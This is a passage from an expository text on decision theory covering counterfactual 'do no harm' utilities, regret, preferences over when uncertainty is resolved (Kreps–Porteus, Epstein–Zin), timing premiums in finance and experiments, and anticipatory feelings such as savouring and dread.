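so by this rule she should keep the gun that is more likely to kill her. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this makes no sense.

The result is the same for any credit below five sixths for a life saved, not just one half. If she starts with the seven-chamber gun instead, switching to the six-chamber gun is worth 0.5 · 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12. So with these numbers, under this rule she should keep whichever gun she starts with.

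### Averaging before comparing

Gelman and Mikhaeil could have gone back to standard utility, which counts only survival, but that would discard the maxim. Instead they change the order of the calculation. In the roulette case they treat each potential outcome as random, and replace it with the player's chance of survival. Only then do they compare the two guns and apply the half weight to the gain:

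0.5 · (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

This is above zero, so she should switch.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think averaging is appropriate only in some cases. Suppose a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails for the one sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the one seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in the gun example, but each patient's potential outcomes are fixed facts about her body. Some identifiable patients would die because of the switch, and Gelman and Mikhaeil allow that a doctor might reasonably refuse to make it. They also imagine a company that is about to lose all customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by six, but could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by seven instead. These outcomes are fixed too, but nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups,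 so averaging could make sense. They think one has to ask why the asymmetry matters before choosing the calculation.

Koch and colleagues reject this remedy. They point out that a utility defined for life and death (1 and 0) doesn't settle what to do with a five-in-six chance of life. At least three formulas agree whenever y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1, but give different results once one puts in the survival chances:

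| Value of switching | Result for the two guns |
|---|---|
| Half the gain in survival, or minus the whole loss | 1/84 |
| 0.5 if survival rises, −1 if it falls | 0.5 |
| 0.5·(1 − y₀)·y₁ − y₀·(1 − y₁) | −1/21 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use the first formula. Koch and colleagues restate their remedy in the second form and show that the third, which is just as faithful to the original utility, again leads to choosing the deadlier gun. Using the third formula amounts to assuming that the guns are independent. The first also depends on an assumption, because its 1/84 is what the original rule yields if everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the other.

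Another complaint is that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve, since the player now always picks the gun with the higher chance of survival. That is true of the guns, but the asymmetry can still affect the choice when there is more than one kind of patient. Suppose a new headache treatment raises the success rate by 10 points for half of the patients and lowers it by 6 points for the other half, and the doctor must give everyone the same treatment. The new treatment raises the average success rate by 2 points, but if gains count for half, it scores 0.5 · 5 − 0.5 · 6 = −0.5, so she keeps the old one.

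Koch and colleagues also show that the remedied rule can violate independence. In their example, everybody in three towns gets the new treatment. In the first town it saves people who would all have died, and in the second it kills people who would all have lived. In the third, 40% of people are like those in the first town and 60% are like those in the second. By independence, the third town should rank above the second, but Koch and colleagues' version of the rule ranks the two equally because survival falls in both. The violation depends on their restatement of the rule. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula gives the third town −0.2 and the second −1, so the third ranks higher, as independence requires.

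### The axioms on a larger space

Gelman and Mikhaeil said that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Koch and colleagues answer that this depends on what the preferences are about. If an outcome records the decision and all the potential outcomes, including those that never came about, then "died after switching, would have lived otherwise" is a different outcome from "died after switching, would have died anyway". An agent's preferences over lotteries of these richer outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

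The proof is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to a longer list of outcomes. It shows that someone can penalise harm without contradicting herself. But it holds for every utility function over these outcomes, including the one that favours the six-chamber gun, so it gives no reason to adopt any particular one. Koch and colleagues accept this, and think a statistician should find the best decision for a given utility function and leave the choice of that function to the decision-maker.

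They defend the roulette utility by applying it to a judge who chooses between releasing an arrested person and imposing cash bail, which can lead to detention. With the same numbers as before, 83% of those released would not be rearrested before trial, compared with 86% of those given bail. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of people and causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to do harm than to fail to prevent it may reasonably prefer release, even though it leads to more rearrests.

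The preference for release is plausible, but explaining it does not require a counterfactual utility. Bail burdens the people who receive it, whatever they would have done without it. If that burden is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, release already has the higher standard utility.

An agent who satisfies a fifth axiom as well as the other four has a standard utility function. The fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between any two situations that involve the same decision, the same kind of person and the same chances for what actually happens, and differ only in what would have happened under other decisions. This is close to consequentialism, although it still allows a decision to have a disutility of its own.

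The larger space has a drawback like the one Savage's impossible acts illustrated. The agent must rank combinations of a policy and a population. A doctor, for example, has to say whether she would rather use the old antidote in one city or the new one in another city with different patients. She must also rank policies that depend on every patient's potential outcomes, which no doctor can know. If she compares treatments only within one population, her preferences don't determine how much better or worse she thinks it is to treat a patient who would live anyway than one who would die anyway, so part of her utility is left undetermined.

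### Where the cycles return

Preferences over potential outcomes must still guide choices among ordinary lotteries, and Koch and colleagues describe two ways they can do so. In the first, which they call menu-dependent, the agent compares each option only with the others on the current menu. The agent in the die game chose this way, so her cycle returns. She is still consistent on the larger space, because "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" are different outcomes, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

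Sawant and Stensrud raised the same problem for medicine in 2026. They describe three treatments with results on a scale from 1 to 6:

- a gives 4 to five patients in six, and 1 to the sixth.
- b gives 2 to half the patients and 5 to the other half.
- c gives 3 to five patients in six, and 6 to the sixth.

Suppose a doctor compares treatments in pairs and prefers the one that would more often give the patient the better outcome. The doctor then ranks b at least as high as a, a above c, and c at least as high as b, which is a cycle. The cycle holds however the potential outcomes are correlated, so no discovery about the patients could remove it.

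In the second, context-dependent method, the agent fixes the whole list of options in advance and compares each with all the others, even if only two are still available. Each option then has a single value, so her preferences cannot cycle. Koch and colleagues think this suits a doctor who wants the best of three treatments. However, the doctor's choice between a and b may depend on a treatment she cannot use, and her ranking of ordinary lotteries can still violate independence. If an agent instead keeps the menu-dependent method and wants to avoid cycles for all lotteries and all correlations between them, her utility must be a standard one, apart from a term that is the same whichever option she takes.

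### What a trial can show

A trial can show only the survival rate under each treatment. It cannot show how many patients a new treatment kills who would otherwise have lived, because nobody takes both treatments in the same circumstances. The value of −1/21 for the guns was calculated by assuming that they were independent. For patients with the same survival rates, the share killed by switching could be anything from zero to one seventh. The value of switching then ranges from 1/84, where the rule recommends switching, to −5/84, where it recommends against it. Koch and colleagues note that a cautious doctor can judge each policy by its worst case, but that this may leave her with no recommendation.

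Koch and Imai earlier showed that the expected value of a counterfactual utility can always be estimated from such data only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. The new paper adds the matching axiom, which lets the agent care about what would have happened but not about how the potential outcomes are correlated.

Suppose the judge minds bail only for people who would have behaved well if released. The penalty then depends only on the decision and y₀, so this utility is additive, and she can estimate its expected value from the rearrest rate under release. But penalizing her for needless bail leads to the same choices as rewarding her for releasing people who behave well, and that reward depends only on what actually happens. With two options, an additive utility always ranks policies within a population as some standard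 utility does, but with three the ranking can differ. For example, a surgeon might count it against an operation if a mild drug would have cured the patient. Her ranking of surgery against no treatment then depends on how well the drug works, which no standard utility can reproduce.

The half-credit rule for the guns is not additive, because a life counts as saved only if y₀ is 0 and y₁ is 1. Strict "do no harm" utilities are therefore coherent, but ordinary trial data cannot determine which option is best under them.

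### Does the maxim mean this?

In May 2026, Gelman responded to an earlier version of the paper in a blog post with the same title, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. He hoped the paper would clear up the issues for people interested in them, but he did not see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals. He said he had never thought that regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory. He did not dispute the theorem, which cannot resolve this kind of doubt.

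Mikhaeil conceded more a few days later in *The Application Matters*, accepting that the roulette case may show only that nobody holds such a utility when playing roulette. He then asked whether doctors hold it. The maxim does not come from the Hippocratic Oath, and Mikhaeil cites a 2005 paper in which Cedric Smith traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. Taken literally, the maxim would rule out almost every effective drug. An older Hippocratic text contains the instruction "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as a commitment to each patient and to the standards of the craft, not as a rule for weighing one patient's death against another's survival. His objection concerns the usual motivation for these utilities, and someone could still hold one for other reasons.

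A commenter on the post compared the utilities with omission bias, the tendency to give harms caused by acting more weight than harms caused by failing to act. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine that occasionally kills, even though the disease kills many more children. The commenter asked which policy people would choose if they did not know whether the vaccine would harm or save them. They would want the vaccine, just as the player wants the safer gun.

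### Valuing what might have been

Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson developed a theory in which counterfactuals matter in themselves. They extend Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions, by adding propositions about what would have been the case. They replace the single possible world with a sequence of worlds. The first is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would have been actual if some supposition had been true. An agent assigns a desirability to each sequence, and a proposition's desirability is the probability-weighted average over the sequences in which it is true.

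Getting nothing can then be worse if you would have had a million by choosing otherwise than if you would have had nothing anyway. Someone who makes the Allais choices can maximise desirability, and so can Diamond's planner, who thinks it matters that Bob would have had the good if the coin had landed the other way. Standard expected utility is a special case that requires, among other things, that the value of what happens never depend on what would have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the full set of conditions for this special case has highly implausible implications about what an agent may believe.

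The theory does not depend on the chooser feeling anything, so it applies even when the draw takes place after the chooser's death. Like Jeffrey's theory, it also does not rely on acts that nobody could perform.

The philosopher Bruno Verbeek claimed in 2001 that consequentialism excludes such concerns. One could defend this by counting only what an act brings about as its consequences. Choosing A₃ does not bring it about that A₄ would have paid a million, since that was true already. But choosing A₃ can bring it about that the chooser gets nothing when she could have had a million, and an ordinary description of her situation might well mention this. To exclude it, we have to restrict outcomes to features that involve no comparison with other options. This would also exclude Maurice's cowardice and the rudeness of taking the last apple. If we adopt the restriction, people with these concerns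 are not consequentialists, but we still need an argument that they are irrational.

### A reason or a feeling to manage?

The regret term in Bell's formula can stand for a feeling the agent expects to have, or for her judgement that an outcome is worse because of what she gave up. If she will never learn what the other option would have yielded, she can feel only the regret she has grounds for, but the judgement doesn't depend on her finding out.

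Bell took up such cases in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) and also observed that people may pay a premium to avoid results that would make them regret a decision. Somasundaram and Diecidue measured such premiums experimentally in *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (2017). Most subjects were averse to regret, and feedback affected their attitudes to both risk and regret, which suggests that people are at least partly trying to avoid a feeling. But the subjects' attitudes to risk did not match regret theory's predictions, so the experiment is better evidence that people are averse to regret than that the theory's formulas are correct.

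An expected feeling gives the agent a reason in the way an expected headache does. She should take it into account, but she should not give up more utility to avoid it than she would lose by using the best available remedy. On the Allais tickets with the original regret penalty, A₃ is worth 10.2 without the regret and 9.9 with it, while A₄ is worth 10. If taking a pill that prevented regret lowered her utility by less than 0.2, she should take the pill and choose A₃. Someone who would refuse the pill because the loss would be just as bad if she felt nothing holds the view that Bradley and Stefánsson describe, on which her reason is what she gave up and her regret is only a response to it.

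Self-reproach is a poor reason of either kind. If A₃ was the better choice given what she knew, she has nothing to reproach herself for when ticket 1 comes up. If it was the worse choice, something other than the reproach must have made it worse. She may know she will blame herself unfairly, but then she has reason to try to change the habit as well as to plan around it.

The doctor with the two antidotes has less justification for considering her own feelings, because other people bear the consequences. If she keeps using the old antidote to spare herself the thought of having killed someone, about a thousand more of the 42,000 patients will die. To justify keeping it, she would need a reason that the patients could share, and patients who don't know which genetic condition they have would ask for the new antidote.

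## Caring about when uncertainty is resolved

Two options can lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities and still differ in when the agent learns which outcome she will get. A student may want her exam result at once, while a traveller may put off opening a bill until she is home. Standard theory can explain why someone wants news early enough to act on it. It less easily explains why someone cares about the timing of news that will not change anything she does.

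### News that changes plans and news that doesn't

*Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016) gives an example of each. Anna has £50 to last her two evenings. Tomorrow's dinner will cost £25, and she cannot miss it. Tonight she would like a £50 steak, and she holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying £50. If the draw is before tonight's dinner, she has an even chance of eating steak. If it is tomorrow, she can spend only £25 tonight. She wants the early draw because it may change what she eats, and expected utility theory can account for this if the outcomes describe her meals.

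On another occasion, Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. She will have to pay the same fee whether she asks about it now or later. She would rather find out at the end of the holiday, because learning that the fee is high would spoil the days she has left. If outcomes include only what she pays and when, asking now and asking later count as the same option, and the theory implies that she should not care when she finds out.

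Around 1970, economists studied the practical value of early news, mainly for people who must decide how much to spend before they know their future income. Someone who learns her income sooner can plan better, so her wish to know it early is weak evidence that she likes early news for its own sake. To isolate that preference, theorists consider uncertainty about consumption itself, where finding out sooner doesn't change how much she will consume.

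The two motives can conflict. Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, mentions people who put off seeing a doctor for fear of bad news, although an early diagnosis would help them plan. Anna's case differs from that of Ruth, who left the card face down because looking would have changed her choice, since Anna has no choice to make.

### Temporal lotteries

In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a theory in which the timing of news can matter in itself. Their agent ranks temporal lotteries, which specify the prizes, their probabilities, and when each part of the uncertainty is resolved. A temporal lottery is defined backwards from the last date, when it is just an amount to consume. On any earlier date, it is an amount to consume on that date together with a lottery over the temporal lotteries she may face on the next. Tossing a coin today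 to decide what she gets tomorrow is therefore a different temporal lottery from tossing the coin tomorrow, and she may prefer either.

She values them with a recursive formula:

Vₜ = W(cₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁])

Here cₜ is what she consumes at date t, E[Vₜ₊₁] is the expected value of her position at the next date, and W combines the two. W always increases with E[Vₜ₊₁], but not necessarily linearly.

Suppose that tomorrow's position will be worth 10 or 0, with equal chances, and that W squares the expected value of tomorrow (ignoring today's consumption). If the coin lands today, she already knows whether tomorrow is worth 10 or 0 when she applies W. Before the toss, her value is the average of the two squares:

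½ · 10² + ½ · 0² = 50

If the coin lands tomorrow, she must take the average first and then square it:

(½ · 10 + ½ · 0)² = 25

She prefers the early toss. If W took the square root instead, the early toss would be worth 1.58 and the late toss 2.24, so she would prefer the late toss. In general, she prefers early resolution if W curves upwards in its second argument and late resolution if it curves downwards. If W is linear in that argument, she is indifferent to timing and maximises expected utility.

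Kreps and Porteus also gave an example with money, which Faria works through. The agent receives 5 today, and a coin toss determines whether she receives 10 or nothing tomorrow. Tomorrow she will value her position at the square root of the total, and today she values it at the square of the value she expects it to have tomorrow. An early toss is worth ½ · 5 + ½ · 15 = 10. A late toss is worth the square of the average of √5 and √15, which is 9.33. On this scale a sure total of 9.33 is worth 9.33, so she would give up 0.67 out of an expected total of 10 to have the coin tossed today. She is averse to a risk that resolves tomorrow but neutral towards the same risk if it resolves today.

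How much she would pay depends on how much there is to find out. Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024) show in *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty* that for small amounts of news, the gain from hearing it early is roughly proportional to the variance in future utility that the news reveals. This parallels the standard result that the amount a risk-averse person would pay to avoid a small gamble is roughly proportional to the gamble's variance.

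### What the agent gives up

Both tosses give her the same final probabilities of the same payments on the same dates. Since she prefers one, she violates reduction, at least for chance events on different dates. She therefore also violates Hammond's invariance premise, which includes reduction.

The agent's preferences still satisfy independence among lotteries that resolve on the same date, so she does not make Allais's choices in a single draw. Faria, following Uzi Segal, points out that the version of independence used in arguments about whole decision trees combines two conditions, reduction and a condition on mixing lotteries within a single date. The agent violates only reduction.

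She also satisfies separability, since W depends only on what she consumes now and what lies ahead. She is dynamically consistent because W rises with its second argument, so a position that will be worth more to her tomorrow than another already contributes more to today's value. She can therefore solve a tree by backward induction, and unlike Ruth she never needs to pay for a device that binds her.

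Someone who pays for an early toss gets what she paid for if she cares about having the news, even though nothing she does will depend on the result. A critic who calls this a waste of money assumes that only the final probabilities of payments should matter to her. Faria concludes that reduction is a reasonable requirement for a simple choice made at one moment, but not for one in which the agent has to live through the wait.

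### Risk and time together

Economists most often use the version of this theory that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989. They wanted to separate two attitudes that expected utility theory ties together, aversion to risk and willingness to shift consumption over time. Economists measure the second by how much someone rearranges her spending over time when the return on saving rises. In the usual expected utility model, a single curved function describes both attitudes, so a person who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption from year to year. The two seem to be different, though, since someone may be happy to live frugally for a decade in order to live well afterwards and still refuse to gamble.

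The Epstein–Zin formula uses a separate parameter for each:

Vₜ = [cₜ^ρ + β·(E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

Risk aversion is 1 − α, willingness to shift consumption over time is 1/(1 − ρ), and β is the weight on the future. The agent first uses α to turn tomorrow's uncertain value into an equally good sure value, then uses ρ to combine that sure value with today's consumption.

The formula has no third parameter for timing, so α and ρ determine her attitude to early news. She prefers early resolution if α is below ρ, prefers late resolution if α is above ρ, and is indifferent if they are equal, which is the expected utility case. Equivalently, she prefers early resolution if her risk aversion is greater than one divided by her willingness to shift consumption.

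Suppose that on Monday she knows she will consume 36 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she will consume 36 or 4, depending on a fair coin. Let ρ be ½, which makes her willingness to shift consumption 2, and let β be 1. With a risk aversion of 2, α is −1. If the coin lands on Monday, the two days together are worth (√36 + √36)² = 144 or (√36 + √4)² = 64, and a sure value as good as this gamble is 88.6. If the coin lands on Wednesday, she first replaces Wednesday's 36 or 4 with an equally good sure amount, 7.2. The two days are then worth (√36 + √7.2)² = 75.4. Other levels of risk aversion give different results:

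| Risk aversion | Coin lands on Monday | Coin lands on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 75.4 |

An early toss makes the combined value of both days uncertain, and the better result is 2.25 times the worse. With a late toss, the agent applies her risk aversion to Wednesday alone, where the better result is nine times the worse. The more she dislikes risk, the more this wider ratio lowers the value she places on the late toss.

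### A third of a lifetime's consumption

The share of her consumption that someone would give up to learn everything at the start is called her timing premium. In the last row of the table it is 1 − 75.4/88.6, or 15%. (If we multiply all her consumption by some factor, its value changes by the same factor, so the ratio can be read as a share of consumption.)

In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014), Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki applied this measure to models that economists use to explain share and bond prices. They complained that researchers had studied what their parameters implied about risk and saving but had ignored what they implied about timing. The best-known of these models, by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron (2004), explains several puzzles about asset prices at once. *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty* (Meissner and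 Pfeiffer, 2017) reports that the consumer in that model would give up 31% of lifetime consumption to have all the uncertainty resolved early. In a different model, in which economic disasters arise within the economy, the figure was 17%.

The consumer could not use this information to save more, change jobs or insure herself. Yet she would give up almost a third of all her future consumption just to know the rest in advance. Epstein and his co-authors doubted that anyone would give up so much. They relied on introspection because there were no direct measurements to compare with the figure. But the burden of proof seems to fall on those who use the model, since they chose its parameters to fit asset prices, not to match how much people value knowing early.

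### One coin or many

To see why finance models need such parameters, consider three ways of paying someone $100 or nothing every day for ten years, which Skiadas uses as an illustration:

- A new coin, tossed each day, decides that day's payment.
- A single coin, tossed today, decides all the payments together.
- Today someone tosses a separate coin for every day.

Most people would call the single coin riskier than the daily coins, because a run of daily tosses will include both good and bad days. Yet an expected utility formula that adds up utilities over days and possible results ranks all three equally.

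The Epstein–Zin agent can distinguish them. With the parameters from the last row of the table, and consumption of either 36 or 4 on each of the two days, a single coin for both days is worth 28.8 to her, and two coins tossed at the start are worth 39.7. She learns everything at once in both cases, so the difference of 10.9 comes entirely from hedging: a bad Tuesday may be followed by a good Wednesday. If Wednesday's coin is instead tossed on Wednesday, the value falls from 39.7 to 34.0 because she has to wait for the news. She still prefers the daily coins to the single one, but by less than hedging alone would justify.

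Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies this trade-off between hedging and early news in general. When a risk persists, bad times tend to follow bad times. This leaves less room for hedging, but it also lets people learn more about the future from today's results, which those who like early news value. Stanca proves that, for recursive preferences that favour early news whatever the weight on the future, the hedging motive always outweighs the taste for early news if and only if relative risk aversion does not fall as the value at stake rises. Epstein–Zin preferences satisfy this condition.

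In Bansal and Yaron's model, changes in consumption growth persist for a long time, so investors demand a high return on shares, even though their preference for early news lowers the return they demand. Stanca therefore proposes another check on such models, the persistence premium, which is the share of wealth that someone would give up to remove all persistence from consumption growth. With standard parameters, this premium is also unreasonably high, judged against existing experiments. He suggests a more flexible function for risk, which partly separates risk aversion from the preference for early news and can explain why investors favour bonds while assuming less extreme risk aversion.

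### Measuring the premium

Most experiments on timing had used money, which leaves the motive unclear because people can plan around a payment they know is coming. Meissner and Pfeiffer instead had their subjects consume in the laboratory. Subjects came to three sessions, the second a week after the first and the third four weeks after the second. In each of the last two sessions, they spent 90 minutes watching YouTube or dragging sliders to set positions on a screen, a task designed to be dull. Each of these sessions had 180 units of 30 seconds to divide between the two activities.

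In one set of choices, a coin toss decided whether subjects would do 10 or 170 units of work in the third session. Under option A, they tossed the coin at the end of the first session and did 80 units of work in the second. Under option B, they did between 10 and 150 units in the second session, depending on the choice they were given, and tossed the coin at the start of the third, just before doing the work. Someone who still chose A when B required less work was giving up video time to learn the result five weeks sooner.

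On average, the 61 participants would give up 4.52% of their consumption for the early toss, or about four minutes of video given expected consumption of 190 units under option A. Most were indifferent to timing, but a minority strongly preferred the early toss, which raised the average. Nobody strongly preferred the late toss. Meissner and Pfeiffer note that this small premium may overstate how much people value early news for its own sake, because some subjects may have found it useful to know how they would spend the session.

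We cannot compare 4.52% directly with the 31% from finance, because the experiment concerned one afternoon of boredom and the model concerns a lifetime of consumption. A second test avoids this problem. Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each subject's attitudes to risk and to spreading work over time, and used the Epstein–Zin formula to predict that subject's timing premium in the same experiment. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the measured premiums. Errors in measuring the parameters would weaken any correlation, and the sample was small. Still, the experiment gave no evidence for the formula's distinctive implication that risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption jointly determine the taste for early news.

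In the version published in 2022, roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent, and predicted and measured premiums were negatively correlated. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) cites these results as a reason to look for a model that does not assume a timing preference for people who may have none.

### Indifference to timing without expected utility

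Kreps and Porteus had proved that if their agent is indifferent to timing, her formula reduces to expected utility. She then loses the separation between risk and time that motivated Epstein and Zin. Kubler and colleagues return to an older formula, which Larry Selden and Ivar Stux proposed in 1978 and which keeps both the separation and the indifference. For each future date, the agent replaces her uncertain consumption with an equally good sure amount, ĉₜ, using her attitude to risk. She then values the resulting stream as though it were certain:

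V = u(c₁) + β·u(ĉ₂) + β²·u(ĉ₃) + …

Since ĉₜ depends only on the probabilities of different amounts at date t, it makes no difference when she hears the news.

This approach gives up dynamic consistency. In this example, u is the square root function, β is 1, and each sure amount is calculated with a risk aversion of 2, as before. A coin will land on Tuesday morning. After tails, the agent consumes 4 on both Tuesday and Wednesday. After heads, she can choose to consume either 36 on both days or 81 on Tuesday and 16 on Wednesday.

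| | Even plan (36, 36) | Uneven plan (81, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday, before the toss | 5.37 | 5.29 |
| On Tuesday, after heads | 12 | 13 |

On Monday she plans to consume evenly, because the possible 4 weighs so heavily in Tuesday's sure amount that raising the good result from 36 to 81 hardly increases it. Once the coin lands heads, 4 is no longer possible, and she switches to the uneven plan. Like Ruth, she faces a choice between naive, sophisticated and resolute behaviour.

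Kubler and colleagues leave this conflict in the formula and ask when it would affect an investor who decides at each date how much to consume and how to invest the rest. For the power utility functions used here, they prove that her choices are consistent if and only if, on any given date, the best portfolio offers her the same certainty-equivalent return whatever has happened so far. This condition holds, for example, if the odds of each return on that date do not depend on earlier returns. She then consumes the same fraction of her wealth after good news as after bad, and has no reason to revise her plan.

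Under this condition, an Epstein–Zin investor with the same attitudes to risk and time buys the same assets and consumes the same amounts. The two investors would disagree if someone offered to reveal all the returns in advance, since the Epstein–Zin investor might pay a great deal for that, but no such offer exists in markets of this kind. We therefore cannot tell from what investors buy whether they care about timing, and a model can reproduce the asset prices without implying any timing premium.

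When returns do not meet the condition, an inconsistent investor does worse than one who could stick to her original plan. For an investor with a risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues estimate a loss of about 1% when her willingness to shift consumption is between 0.5 and 0.75, less when it is lower, and about 4% when it is 1.5. They warn against comparing these losses directly with the timing premiums of Epstein and colleagues, who studied more complicated economies. The result also depends on restricting the choices an agent faces and does not extend to decision trees in general.

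### Near-certainty and the patient

Pope and Selten (2009), in *Risk in a Simple Temporal Framework for Expected Utility Theory*, admire Kreps and Porteus for introducing temporal lotteries but reject the formula for valuing them. They start from the plausible requirement that if someone is almost certain to get a particular outcome, it should hardly matter when she learns whether she will.

They argue that the theory can meet this requirement only if timing never matters. On their reading, it gives each outcome a utility that may depend on the date the news arrives, then weights these utilities by the outcomes' probabilities. As one outcome becomes nearly certain, the total approaches that outcome's utility, which still depends on the date. Timing would therefore matter even when there was almost nothing left to learn.

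However, the squaring example meets the requirement and still makes timing matter. Let the chance that tomorrow is worth 10 rise towards certainty:

| Chance of 10 | Early toss | Late toss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 |
| 99% | 99 | 98.01 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The gap closes because the value of the late toss is the square of an average, whereas Pope and Selten assume it is a weighted sum of utilities attached to outcomes. Independence holds among lotteries that resolve on the same date, but this does not require the values of lotteries for every date to be weighted sums on a single scale. Their argument therefore refutes a simpler theory than the one Kreps and Porteus proposed.

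Pope and Selten's other objection is harder to answer because it concerns independence within a single date. A patient has a rare nerve disease. In 50 months, he has a 45% chance of going blind, a 45% chance of losing his sense of balance, and a 10% chance of suffering no harm. He will learn which after 46 months. A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise the chance of blindness to 90%. He would slightly prefer a 90% chance of losing his balance to a 90% chance of blindness. The treatment gives him the second of these prospects, while going untreated is an even mixture of the two, so by independence he should prefer to go untreated.

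Yet he may reasonably take the treatment, because he would then know which misfortune to prepare for. He could learn Braille and get used to the idea of blindness without also thinking about life without balance. All the uncertainty resolves after 46 months whether or not he takes the treatment, so a preference for early or late news cannot explain his choice.

Part of this reason is practical. Learning Braille is a decision, and if we add it to the tree, we can explain without giving up the independence axiom why he wants to narrow down the possibilities. This doesn't explain the emotional part. Suppose he can do nothing to prepare and finds blindness and loss of balance equally bad. In the Kreps–Porteus formula, a gamble between two equally good positions is worth exactly as much as either one, so he should be indifferent to the treatment. But he may still find it easier to live for four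 years with one fear than with two.

Pope and Selten think theorists should spend less effort on axioms and more on listing what people enjoy or suffer before they decide, while they wait for the result, and after they know it. Their approach could include the patient's fears, but it gives no general formula, so its predictions depend on what the analyst lists.

### Hope

So far, most of the evidence and models favour early news. Faria is more interested in reasons to wait. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may get most of her enjoyment from the time before the draw. Someone who won't learn the result of an important election until a year later can spend that year hoping it went well. Faria treats hope as a preference for leaving uncertainty unresolved. In the Kreps–Porteus formula, this preference corresponds to a function W that curves downwards, like the square root.

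We could instead include hope in the outcome, so that "nothing, after a year of hope" differs from "nothing, at once". Faria objects that hope does not belong to any single outcome. It depends on the range of outcomes that are still possible and on time passing before one of them occurs. Including hope in the outcome also brings back impossible lotteries, such as one that gives "nothing, after a year of hope" for certain. A temporal lottery avoids this because the wait is part of the lottery's structure, and the outcome is still just "nothing".

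She also thinks redescription changes the character of hope by making it one more consequence to add to or subtract from the others. This argument is weaker, because her own model also puts hope into a calculation, as the exponent in a formula. She does not claim to have refuted redescription, and thinks no argument can do so completely. She argues that making time explicit gives a better model where waiting matters, and that this requires giving up only reduction.

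The curve shows that someone wants to wait, but not why. Anna puts off asking about the car park because she fears a high fee, while the ticket holder puts off the draw because she enjoys imagining a win. The same square root could describe both. One person may also want to keep hoping about a lottery ticket but get a medical test result as soon as possible. We can fit this by letting W curve downwards where the stakes are pleasant and upwards where they are unpleasant, but we have to know how the person feels about each wait before we can choose the shape.

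## Anticipated feelings: savouring, dread and anxiety

The Kreps–Porteus formula represents Anna's wish not to hear about the parking fee only through the shape of a curve. Other economists include the feeling itself in the model as anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels before an outcome because of what she believes about it. Jeremy Bentham had already counted the pleasures and pains of expectation as part of utility in 1789. A century later, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought that people store goods largely for the pleasure of looking forward to using them.

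### What people pay for a delayed kiss

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice or to gain four dollars, and how much to avoid losing four dollars, losing a thousand dollars or receiving a non-lethal electric shock. He told them to treat each event as certain to happen, either immediately or after a delay of between three hours and ten years.

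Economists usually account for delay by discounting. They multiply the utility of an event by a factor that shrinks as the event gets further away. People who discount want good things soon and bad things late. The students' answers about money fitted this pattern, but their answers about a kiss and a shock did not. On average they would pay about 1.8 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one. The amount fell with longer delays, and for a kiss in ten years they would pay much less than for an immediate one. They would pay about the same to avoid a shock now as to avoid one in three days, but nearly twice as much to avoid one in ten years.

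Changing the discount rate cannot fix this. A negative rate would make the kiss's value grow without limit as the delay lengthened, and it would make people want to wait for their four dollars too. Loewenstein chose the kiss partly to rule out other explanations. A film star's kiss is no scarcer today than in three days, and it is hard to see what preparation would take three days but not one.

The survey was small and hypothetical, and the three-day price of the kiss exceeded the immediate price by less than two standard errors. The evidence on dread is stronger, because earlier experiments with real shocks gave similar results. Loewenstein also asked 37 students the least they would accept, paid immediately, to clean a hundred hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two asked for less when the job was a year away.

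### Loewenstein's formula

Loewenstein keeps ordinary discounting and adds the feelings that come before the event. For an event that is over quickly, his formula reduces to

V(T) = u · [e^(−rT) + α · (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r)]

Here T is the delay, u is the utility of the event itself, and r is the ordinary discount rate. At any moment during the wait, the person feels pleasure or dread of strength α·u·e^(−δ·time left), where α measures how vividly she can imagine the event and δ measures how quickly the feeling weakens as the time left increases. The first term in the brackets is the event's discounted utility, and the second adds up the discounted feelings during the wait.

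Let u = 1 and α = 1, with r = 0.05 and δ = 1 per day:

| Delay | Event alone | Event and savouring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 0.95 | 1.57 |
| 3 days | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| 10 days | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| 30 days | 0.22 | 0.46 |

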